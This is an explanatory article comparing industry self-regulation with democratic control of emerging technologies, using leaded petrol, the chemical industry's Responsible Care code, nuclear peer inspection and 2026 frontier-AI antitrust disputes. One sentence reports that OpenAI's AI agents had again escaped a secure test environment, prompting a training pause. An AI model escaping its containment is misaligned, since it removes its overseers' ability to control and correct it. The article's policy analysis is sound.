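# Industry self-regulation and democratic control of emerging technologies

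## What do self-regulation and democratic control of innovation mean?

Under industry self-regulation, companies write, apply and enforce their own rules on the risks of their products, either individually or through an industry body. Democratic control of innovation means that citizens, or bodies that answer to them, make decisions about those risks or about the pace and direction of research. The choice between the two has come up in chemicals, nuclear power and DNA synthesis (making genetic material to order). It now comes up most often over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

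In September 2026 President Donald Trump told reporters that there was "tremendous self-policing" among AI companies, as Kinnard reported in *'We can't stifle it'* (2026). In June OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had written in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that decisions about the pace of AI should be made through democratic processes, not by any single company. Trump was talking mainly about safety checks and OpenAI about speed, so a person could agree with both. People who argue over who should control a technology often don't specify what they want controlled.

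### From company policy to public choice

Arrangements for controlling a technology differ in who writes the rules and who can punish a breach. The lightest is a single firm's own policy. Among the cases Wong describes in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* is Google, which adopted seven AI principles and promised not to deploy AI in four areas. A company can quickly write such a policy to fit its own products, and it can rewrite the policy just as quickly. Some firms give part of the job to a separate body. Meta set up an Oversight Board to review its decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Wong credits the board with acting quickly and across borders, but Meta funds it, which puts its independence in doubt. AI developers also publish safety frameworks, which list the capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them.

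Under an industry code, several competitors accept the same text. The accord that Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed in September 2026 comes close to one. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agreed to set up internal controls, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee read the results. The accord is a voluntary commitment, a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it.

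In supervised self-regulation, industry does much of the rule-writing, but a public authority requires, approves or enforces the rules. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and makes them liable to fines if they depart from them. In direct regulation, the authority writes the rules itself, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did in 1973 when it ordered a phased cut in the lead content of petrol. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee's history for the European Environment Agency, recounts the episode.

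A government can also decide earlier whether a line of research goes ahead. In the 2010s the US government stopped funding certain experiments that aimed to make highly lethal influenza viruses transmissible among humans or other mammals, while experts assessed the danger. Officials made that decision, so it was democratic only indirectly, in that they answered to an elected government. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article from the time of the funding halt, explains why governments can hold back science more easily than products. Governments pay for much of the research and already review the proposals. Researchers also form small, close networks, and many who are privately funded still follow a public agency's lead.

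These arrangements overlap. Wong points out that governments sometimes turn an industry's own rules into law, partly because few lawmakers know enough about AI to write rules from scratch. This lets governments pass laws sooner, but it may preserve choices that a company first made for commercial reasons.

### Risk, pace and direction

Calls for control of a technology may concern its risks, its pace, or its direction. Risk is the harm a product can do, such as a fuel poisoning people who breathe its exhaust or a chatbot helping someone build a weapon. Pace is how fast a technology's capabilities or use may grow. Direction is which technologies get developed, for whom and for what use. A crash test for cars deals with risk, but not with how many cars a country should have by 2040 (pace) or whether the money would do more good in railways (direction).

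In practice the three overlap. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that confidence in safety must increasingly "set the pace" of AI progress, which ties speed to a judgement about risk. This rule is sensible, but it leaves open who decides when confidence is high enough. A developer that felt confident could speed up regardless of what the public thought about where AI was heading.

OpenAI also shows the difference between making a technology safe and choosing its direction. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), the company wrote that governments, researchers, workers and the public should shape the future of AI, not any one company. In September, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, it set out its three main goals, the first of which was an automated AI researcher, a system that would itself do the work of improving AI. Suppose OpenAI keeps every safety promise while it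 builds this system, running the tests, publishing the results and delaying a release whenever a test fails. It would still have decided alone to build an automated researcher, without breaking any rule, because safety promises do not cover that choice.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the choice with developers. *Social Control of Technological Risks* starts from the presumption that innovation mostly brings benefits, and some countries protect freedom of research in their constitutions. But according to the same article, the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate, concrete and marketable, while the harms tend to come late and be spread thinly across the public, so the developer has less reason to look for them. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling criticise officials and scholars for putting more effort into managing a path that established interests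 have already taken than into asking which path to take. They find that European Union programmes treat innovation as a good in itself, regardless of its kind or the alternatives it shuts out.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a public authority with full powers has to decide when to use them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can easily change a technology while it is young, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling), because industries and habits have grown up around the technology, a process Collingridge called entrenchment.

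Early opinion about a technology can be a poor guide to which of its effects will matter. In 1905 Commercial Motor's *Royal Commission on the Motor Car Acts* named dust as the chief cause of ill feeling against the motor car. A scientist in Los Angeles did not trace smog to exhaust fumes until the 1950s. A regulator who acted on the complaints of 1905 would have resurfaced the roads to reduce dust without addressing exhaust.

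The history of leaded petrol illustrates the whole sequence. In the early 1920s General Motors (GM) wanted an additive to cure "knock", the premature ignition of fuel in its new high-performance engines. Tetraethyl lead and ethyl alcohol both worked. Thomas Midgley, the GM chemist behind the lead additive, praised alcohol to fellow engineers in October 1921 after driving to their meeting on a blend that was 30 per cent alcohol. But alcohol cost more, and according to *Ethyl lead gas history*, GM's researchers also believed they could make more money with lead. Changing course at this stage would have been easy, since no refinery or motorist yet depended on the additive.

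Nobody had measured the effect of leaded petrol on the public. Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, but daily exposure to a little lead dust in the street differed from a factory accident. In 1924, workers who made the lead additive began to hallucinate and die. The US Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925, where the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would build up so gradually that leaded petrol would be almost everywhere before the public or the government noticed. Industry speakers answered that there was no evidence of danger to the public. The Ethyl Corporation, which GM, DuPont and Standard Oil had founded to make the additive, suspended sales while an official committee investigated.

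The committee spent seven months studying 252 people, including chauffeurs and garage attendants. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might show otherwise and urged the government to keep investigating, which the government did not do. In 1926 the Public Health Service recommended a limit of 3 cubic centimetres of additive per gallon, Ethyl quickly agreed, and the pressure for binding rules went away. For the next forty years, Needleman and Gee write, Ethyl and GM conducted and funded all the studies of the additive.

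Their leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive, and later in farmers outside Mexico City. He concluded that such levels were natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that industry had contaminated everyone, including Kehoe's comparison groups. Patterson and his colleagues estimated that modern bodies contained about 600 times as much lead as pre-industrial ones.

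By this time leaded petrol was entrenched. At the peak, in the 1970s and 1980s, virtually every country added lead to motor fuel (*Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*). When the EPA ordered its phase-down, Ethyl and DuPont sued; they won at first, lost on appeal in 1976, and then failed at the Supreme Court. The lead content of American leaded petrol fell below a tenth of a gram per gallon only in 1987 (*Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*). New Zealand had good local research on lead and child health but did not finish removing lead from petrol until 1996 (*Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*). The cuts worked once they came, and between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in American petrol fell by half and the average American's blood lead by 37 per cent. It probably helped that GM had sold Ethyl in 1962 and by 1970 wanted lead out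 of petrol because it ruins catalytic converters.

The story fits Collingridge's scheme only in part. In his account, people learn what a technology does as it spreads. Here several experts saw the danger at the start, and the ignorance lasted partly because the companies that sold the additive also paid for the science. Needleman is not a neutral historian, since he ran the 1979 study that linked lead in children's teeth to lower IQ and the industry attacked him for it. But the committee's caveats from the 1920s support his account, because the committee had asked for the research that the government then did not fund.

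Public bodies were also partly to blame, and their conduct suggests regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it should control. The US Bureau of Mines, which tested the additive on animals with GM's money, agreed to send its drafts to Ethyl for "comments, criticism and approval" and to write "ethyl" where it meant "lead". It is hard to explain this except as capture. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission restrained competitors from criticising the safety of Ethyl's petrol. This is weaker evidence, since an honest agency with access only to industry research might have issued the same order. Genus and Stirling call that situation the "Kehoe problem", in which a few experts dominate a field and their errors become official thresholds. Capture of this sort needs no bribery, and the same people can still control the evidence after direct regulation replaces self-regulation.

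*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that society can sometimes control a technology in time, despite Collingridge's dilemma, because knowledge and control vary from case to case. When a new factory process emits a familiar pollutant, regulators know what to do from the first day. Engineers cannot fully calculate the odds of a rare disaster in civil aviation or nuclear power, but these industries build in layers of precaution because skilled organisations run the systems, the facilities are few or closely standardised, and everybody fears the outcome. According to the article, the hardest cases are technologies with many uses and no clear boundary, including AI. However, frontier AI resembles the easier cases in one way, because a small number of companies build it.

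Collingridge himself advised favouring technologies where a wrong choice would be tolerable, meaning those with short lead times, low fixed costs, small units and alternatives still available. Competition often works against this, because rivals race to improve one design and stop looking at others. A dominant firm can also shut out alternatives deliberately. In the 1930s Ethyl withheld its additive from fuel dealers who used alcohol in their other blends, until it lost an antitrust case at the Supreme Court in 1940. By then the plant that made the best-known American brand of alcohol fuel had closed.

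### Four tests

A company policy and an act of parliament can be compared by asking whether each one detects danger, is binding even when restraint is costly, keeps up with the technology, and gives the people it affects a say.

Companies start with an advantage in detecting harm, since they know their products best and see the test results first. Leaded petrol shows that this advantage is worth little when the same companies choose which studies to run. The case also shows why promises that require little of a firm are weak evidence about the binding force of self-regulation. Ethyl accepted the 1926 limit without a fight, but went to court over the 1973 phase-down, which threatened the product itself.

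Keeping up with new technology can conflict with giving people a say in how it is governed, since leaving people out may be what makes one form of regulation faster than another. Wong observes that law is slow partly because legislatures have to hear many sides and answer to voters, while a company can change its rules without consulting anybody.

In testimony to a US Senate committee in 2023, which appears in the P2P Foundation's *AI as a Subject of Democratic Governance*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued for including the people a technology affects. She said that free people should not live under powers that determine their basic liberties and opportunities if they have no say over those powers. She applied this only to the kinds of AI that have such power, and accepted that many do not. Applying her principle still requires a way to work out whom a technology will affect. Collingridge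 wanted rival interest groups to share power over a technology and each hold a veto, but he never explained how to identify those groups in advance. The people affected by leaded petrol included children across the world, most of whom were not yet born when the experts met in 1925.

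## Why would competing firms restrain themselves, and when would they not?

A company that delays a product for extra safety tests bears the whole cost of the delay, while its customers, neighbours and even competitors share the benefit. For this reason many scholars once expected self-regulation to fail. Mancur Olson in 1965 and Garrett Hardin in 1968 argued influentially that where nobody can compel the members of a group, each member does best by leaving the sacrifice to the others. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later weakened this view by studying fisheries, forests and water supplies whose users had made their own rules and kept to them. These users succeeded where they could negotiate with one another, see who broke the rules and punish those who did.

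### What firms do well

Firms know their products best and can change their own rules quickly, which is useful when the products change every few months. A company with users in forty countries can also apply one rule to all of them, while a national law mostly applies within one country.

Competition can also encourage restraint. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his company had tried to start a "race to the top", in which AI developers compete on safety. This can work where customers benefit from the safety. A bank will pay more for an AI system that doesn't leak its records, but it has much less reason to pay more for one that is less useful to a terrorist, because the people who would suffer are mostly not the bank's customers.

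Knowledge and speed enable a firm to restrain itself, but it also needs a motive, which could be fear that a rival's accident would hurt the firm's own business.

### A reputation that rivals share

Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, argue that firms in an industry share a reputation much as villagers share a fishing ground. Outsiders can rarely tell a careful plant from a careless one, so one firm's failure lowers their opinion of all the firms. When contaminated spinach made the news in the United States, sales of other salad products also suffered. An older study of drug recalls found that a recall by one company lowered the share prices of 50 rivals by about 1 per cent. Governments also treat firms as a group. American officials could not work out which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, so they charged all chemical producers for the clean-up. After the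 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the founding chairman of the industry's new safety body said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

If a careless firm can cost its rivals money, the rivals have a reason to set up a body that makes it more careful. Barnett and King tested this idea on the American chemical industry. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that began with emergency planning and outreach to the towns around chemical plants. From 1990 the association required its members to take part.

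The researchers collected 92 accidents from 1980 to 2000 that injured or killed someone, excluding Bhopal. They followed the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations. For each accident, they measured how far the shares of the firms not at fault had moved from their expected value after five days. A fall below that value meant that investors thought the accident would cost those firms money, for instance through lost sales or new regulation.

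Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent. Between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1 per cent, and after the launch it was negligible.

This is good evidence that chemical firms shared a reputation and that the industry found a way to protect it, but weaker evidence that anybody became safer. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, so safer plants and better publicity would produce the same result. Earlier studies had found that members cut their pollution no faster than other firms, which favours the publicity explanation. Barnett and King suggest that openness explains much of the improvement, because it came from accidents at member firms, whose neighbours already knew something about the risks. The rise after Bhopal is also less certain than the later fall, since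 only about 4 per cent of the observations date from before the disaster.

### A worked example: the precaution a firm declines

Even a firm that takes its reputation seriously will count only the losses that it could itself suffer. Suppose that a precaution costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would cost society $1 trillion, but the firm can lose at most $10 billion, which is everything it owns. After that it is bankrupt and the victims bear the rest. (The figures are invented.)

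| | Loss in a disaster | Value of cutting the risk by one point | Cost of the precaution | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | $10 billion | $100 million | $200 million | −$100 million |
| Society | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $200 million | +$9.8 billion |

The firm declines, even if its managers know the odds exactly and obey every law. It would break even only if it had $20 billion to lose. Requiring it to buy insurance would help, but only up to the amount an insurer could pay.

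A shared reputation narrows the gap slightly. Suppose the firm has four rivals that would each lose $5 billion in value in the disaster. The five firms together now stand to lose $30 billion, so the precaution is worth $300 million to them, and they would gain by splitting its cost. But they would still refuse it at $400 million, although society would gain from it at any cost below $10 billion. An industry body should therefore be better at preventing accidents its members could survive than at preventing the worst ones.

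### Free-riding, adverse selection and moral hazard

The five firms may also fail to share the cost. Each rival gains $50 million from the precaution whether or not it contributes. If one rival refuses, the other four firms can still cover the cost and come out ahead, so each has a reason to refuse. If three refuse, the plan collapses. This free-riding gets worse as an industry grows, because among many firms a single refusal matters less and fewer people notice it.

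Self-regulation is prone to adverse selection because careless firms have the most to gain from a membership that makes them look like careful ones. As more of them join, outsiders have less reason to see membership as a sign of care, and careful firms have less reason to join. Barnett and King found that members of the chemical association tended to be large firms in lines of business with more toxic emissions. This pattern would appear if firms joined to hide among more careful ones, but also if the firms with the most to lose from public anger joined to address it.

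Moral hazard arises after firms join. A firm gains the reputation by joining but bears the expense only if it complies, so it can sign the code and change little. Critics of Responsible Care complained early on that no outside body certified whether members followed the rules. AI safety frameworks raise a similar problem, because a company can weaken the framework it wrote.

### Doing just enough to prevent a law

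Firms may also restrain themselves to avoid government regulation. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, firms first decide how much to cut their pollution voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to organise, which takes time and money. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a binding standard. To prevent this, the firms cut pollution just enough that citizens don't find it worthwhile to organise.

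Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the citizens and winning it would cost them $40 million. They would gain $60 million by campaigning, so an offer from the firms of voluntary cuts worth slightly more than that would persuade them not to. If a campaign would cost $90 million, the firms would need to offer only slightly more than $10 million. If it would cost more than $100 million, a campaign would not be worthwhile, and the firms would not need to offer anything.

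The voluntary cuts in this example are smaller than a law would have required, but the citizens are no worse off because they did not have to campaign for one. The firms are better off, and nobody has spent money on lobbying. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett set out conditions under which everyone gains in this way. They also found that American releases of toxic chemicals fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. Their model predicts this, although those states may have differed in other ways.

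The public does worse when citizens cannot judge what firms offer. Firms have no reason to offer anything to people who will not organise, such as children, people in other countries and those who do not know that a product is harming them. A voluntary measure may also be easier to undo than a law. Once campaigning stops, a firm can drop its promise, and citizens would have to organise again. Public pressure can be hard to revive, as it was after Ethyl accepted the 1926 limit on leaded petrol.

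Self-regulation of this kind therefore depends on the possibility of regulation. A government that rules out legislation in advance removes one of the main reasons for firms to restrain themselves.

### The race to the precipice

Rivalry discourages restraint. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, mathematically models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI.

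Each of the *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ*. Each then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*. Otherwise, a disaster ruins everyone.

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

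Extra safety makes a team's own victory more likely to end well, but it also makes that victory less likely. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, the two effects balance at

*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1.

Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It increases with *μ* because a large *μ* means that skill mostly decides the race, so cutting corners gains a team little. With *μ* = 2 and full enmity, two teams choose complete safety. Four teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and ten teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80 per cent chance. If the four teams disliked losing to one another only half as much, they would choose complete safety.

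Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that knowledge makes the race more dangerous. When each team knows its own capability *c* but not its rivals', it chooses

*s* = *c* / (1 + *e*(*n* − 1)).

Weak teams now take bigger risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise. In the four-team example, the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 60 per cent. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, again capped at 1. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.1, the leader accepts a 90 per cent chance of disaster, because being more careful would tempt the runner-up to overtake it. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk for four teams is about 61 per cent.

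An additional rival does not always increase the risk. If teams know only their own capability and care little about losing to one another, going from two teams to three slightly lowers the risk, because a larger field is likely to have a more skilled leader, who can take more care without losing the lead.

These percentages follow from strong assumptions. The race happens once, the winner takes everything, and every precaution slows a team down. The teams can't make agreements, no regulator can intervene, and there are no small accidents to learn from before the large one. Real AI developers release models repeatedly and publish some of their safety research, and a more reliable model may sell better. Most of these omissions make the model overestimate the danger. But it also assumes that each team knows exactly how much risk it is running, and an overconfident team could be more dangerous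 than any team in the model.

The model is therefore more useful for showing what makes a race worse than for estimating the odds of disaster. Its basic premise does have some support from inside the industry. In July 2026, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

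### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

If every developer wants to slow down but none dares to do it alone, the natural answer is for them to agree to slow down together. Competition law (antitrust, in American usage) makes this difficult. When rivals agree to hold back their products, customers usually end up with worse products or higher prices. American courts judge many kinds of collaboration under the "rule of reason", weighing their good and bad effects on competition. They are much harsher on "naked restraints", agreements that do nothing except limit competition.

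A safety motive does not necessarily make an agreement between competitors legal under antitrust law. In a 1978 case, an American society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly responded favourably the same day, though Altman added that the work need not wait for a waiver. Within days OpenAI said it was already working on safety steps with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026)).

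On 18 September, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that the companies had agreed to progress more slowly than competition would have made them, so subscribers would get less for their money. To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, because executives can publicly praise the same idea on the same day without having made one.

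The plaintiffs objected to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or even an exemption. A company can sometimes stop alone. About a week after the filing, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its AI agents had again escaped a secure test environment. But a pause after an alarming incident is easier to justify to investors than a long slowdown while rivals carry on, which the race model suggests a company will avoid.

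Officials in Washington distrusted the request for a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. Speaking for himself, he reasoned that regulation could keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing ones cooperate (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration called the idea "moat-digging". It describes the exemption that companies sought as broad, whereas Amodei had called the one he proposed narrow. Congress had been more receptive, at least for a time. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had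 secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026.

Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because outsiders might not be able to tell a sincere agreement to slow down for safety from a cartel of market leaders, and one agreement could be both.

Antitrust law may also discourage cooperation that would not harm customers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, says that fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter joint safety testing, information sharing and resource pooling, among other things. ICLE, an American law and economics centre, cites a joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 that covered only models already released to the public. Antitrust worries may explain that limit, but a company has other good reasons to keep an unreleased model from its closest rival.

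Companies also lack up-to-date official advice. The Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the end of its term, and the agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance only in February 2026 (ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026)).

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about an antitrust exemption. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Several pointed to business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan. One expert warned that industries have a long history of using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another wanted regulation in advance instead, arguing that the major developers had already shown that they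 lacked the incentive to keep AI safe. The experts' reluctance is more striking because the Chamber, a business lobby, chose the panel.

Their answers suggest that companies could cooperate on risk in many ways, such as testing each other's models or reporting dangerous incidents. An agreement on pace is harder to defend legally because it directly limits what customers can buy. Developers who want a legally secure collective slowdown will probably need a public authority to order or approve it.

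### When theory predicts success

Self-regulation is most likely to work in an industry with few firms, where each can see what the others are doing and would suffer from their accidents. Its chances are also best if the firms could pay for the worst plausible accident, if citizens can find out about harm and organise easily enough to make a law a real possibility, and if no firm could win the whole market by neglecting safety for a year.

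Membership of an industry scheme must also be a reliable sign of good performance. Barnett and King draw on the economics of signalling to give four conditions for this. Joining must cost too much for poor performers, and good performers must gain more from it than they pay. Someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must check compliance. Customers, insurers or other outsiders must be able to reward or punish individual firms.

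Competition law can also hinder self-regulation. Barnett and King note that in many industries it stops a central body from controlling its members and punishing those that break the rules. An industry body that wants to expel a careless member may therefore need legal powers that only a government can give it.

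## What did self-regulation achieve in chemicals, nuclear power and DNA synthesis?

American chemical companies, nuclear utilities and DNA suppliers have all policed themselves, but under very different conditions. The chemical companies wrote a code with no real penalties. The utilities inspect one another while a federal regulator oversees them, and DNA suppliers screen their orders but compete with firms that don't. The evidence is best for chemicals, because American plants must report what they release and many firms stayed outside the scheme, so researchers can compare members with non-members.

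### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how Responsible Care, the chemical industry's response to Bhopal, worked in its first decade. The trade association adopted the code in October 1989, when the industry was losing public support. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990.

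Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to set up systems but not to achieve particular results. For example, the pollution code required a company to keep reducing its waste and releases, but let it decide by how much. King and Lenox point out that a programme to use less office paper might have been enough. Each company graded its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had not expelled anybody.

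King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register of factory emissions, to find out whether members became cleaner. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business. Firms that joined tended to be better known than the rest and to pollute more than similar firms.

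King and Lenox tested the effect of membership with two statistical models, which produced different results. The first compared members with non-members after allowing for size, public visibility and existing pollution. Members improved more slowly, and the difference was statistically significant. But members may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. For instance, they may have reported their emissions more accurately and so looked dirtier by comparison.

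The second model, a fixed-effects model, removes all lasting differences between firms by comparing each firm only with itself over time. Membership had no significant effect in this model. That result rests on the few firms that joined late or left early, because firms that belonged for the whole period have no time outside the scheme to compare. King and Lenox were cautious about saying that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement, and more confident that the scheme did not speed it up.

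Over the same period, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The reductions sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn outside attention to firms that had not signed it.

### Fewer accidents, more pollution

Responsible Care looks better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Careful firms might be keener to join, which would make the programme look effective even if it did nothing. To get round this, the two economists used pressure from regulators over pollution as a factor that would push firms to join but would not itself affect accidents. By this method, membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. When they instead matched members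 with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

These estimates differ widely. The first implies that members would otherwise have had about 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year. On that basis, the second is a reduction of only about 15 per cent. The larger estimate would be too high if pressure over pollution also led managers to run safer plants. Matching avoids this problem, but it can't account for anything the researchers did not observe, such as how much managers cared about safety before joining. Still, both estimates show fewer accidents, and even the smaller reduction saved an estimated $180 million a year.

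The same two economists found the opposite for pollution. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and again tried to correct for the fact that firms chose whether to join. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to statistically equivalent plants of non-members. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase put members' plants nearly four years behind.

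A natural explanation is that an explosion hurts the company that causes it, while pollution mostly hurts other people. An explosion wrecks the company's plant, injures its staff and disrupts production, so the company gains from learning how its rivals avoid explosions, and nobody has to force it to use what it learns. The trade association ran many workshops where members could exchange this knowledge. But for a company that learned how to cut its emissions, doing so might cost more than it saved.

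This explains the fall in accidents but only part of the pollution. If members simply had no reason to clean up, they should have polluted as much as similar non-members, but they polluted more. Membership may have shielded them from pressure that other firms still faced. King and Lenox had warned that a company accused of carelessness could point to the code as proof of good practice. That defence works better against complaints about emissions, which few outsiders can judge, than against complaints about an explosion, which everyone nearby notices. Accidents may have fallen because they are costly to the firm, because they are hard to hide, or both, and the chemical studies cannot separate the two reasons.

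In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory, as critics had long wanted. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' plants with others between 1996 and 2010, using data from 821 plants, and found no statistically discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

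Accidents are rare enough that a small improvement could have gone undetected. But if the lack of outside checks had been the programme's main fault, emissions should have fallen noticeably after 2005. One possible reason they didn't is that a certifier can only check what a code requires. If the code requires a pollution programme but sets no limit on pollution, a company can pass without polluting less. Experiments in other industries suggest that who pays the auditor also matters.

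### How nuclear utilities police one another

A presidential commission investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and concluded that meeting the government's rules was not enough to make a plant safe. It recommended that the industry set and police its own, higher standards. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026), every American utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it.

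INPO first sends a team to a plant to assess the staff's knowledge and performance, the condition of the equipment, the procedures and the management. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) that INPO was inspecting each plant about every 17 months. By 2010 INPO had done more than 1,200 of these inspections. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, told Camacho that they were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

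INPO then briefs the company's chief executive in person, with the company's managers present. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) explains that INPO originally sent its reports to the whole industry to shame poor performers. Chief executives were nervous about the consequences, and the reviewers began to soften their language. INPO responded by keeping each report from other utilities. James Ellis, then head of INPO, said this made discussion more candid.

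The shaming now takes place once a year in a closed meeting of all the chief executives. INPO's president shows them each utility's name and latest grade, from one (the best) to five. The top performers receive praise and a plaque, and then the group discusses the lowest performers' problems. One chief executive called this "management by embarrassment" and explained that "none of us want to be viewed as a poor performer".

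A poor review can also affect a company's insurance. In 1991 INPO sent its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored insurer that covers plant damage and the cost of replacement electricity. GAO found that the insurers who covered utilities' liability to the public did not receive the reports, so the insurers best placed to reward safety were those that covered the utilities' own losses. According to Camacho, insurers now refer to INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

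Utilities also have a financial stake in one another's safety. If an accident causes more harm than the owner's liability insurance covers, every holder of a reactor licence must contribute. An older NRC document lists the maximum as $83.9 million per reactor for each accident, payable in annual instalments.

INPO has no legal authority over a plant, but the NRC can close one. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases.

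INPO can also go over the heads of a plant's managers. At Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, INPO found managers unwilling to enforce its standards, and a year later it again found serious problems. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the chief executive and met him privately, but the next review was still poor. INPO then formed a panel of industry figures, who criticised the senior managers so harshly that the company's board pushed them into early retirement. Their successors made the changes INPO wanted. Peer pressure eventually worked, but only after the plant had received at least three bad reviews.

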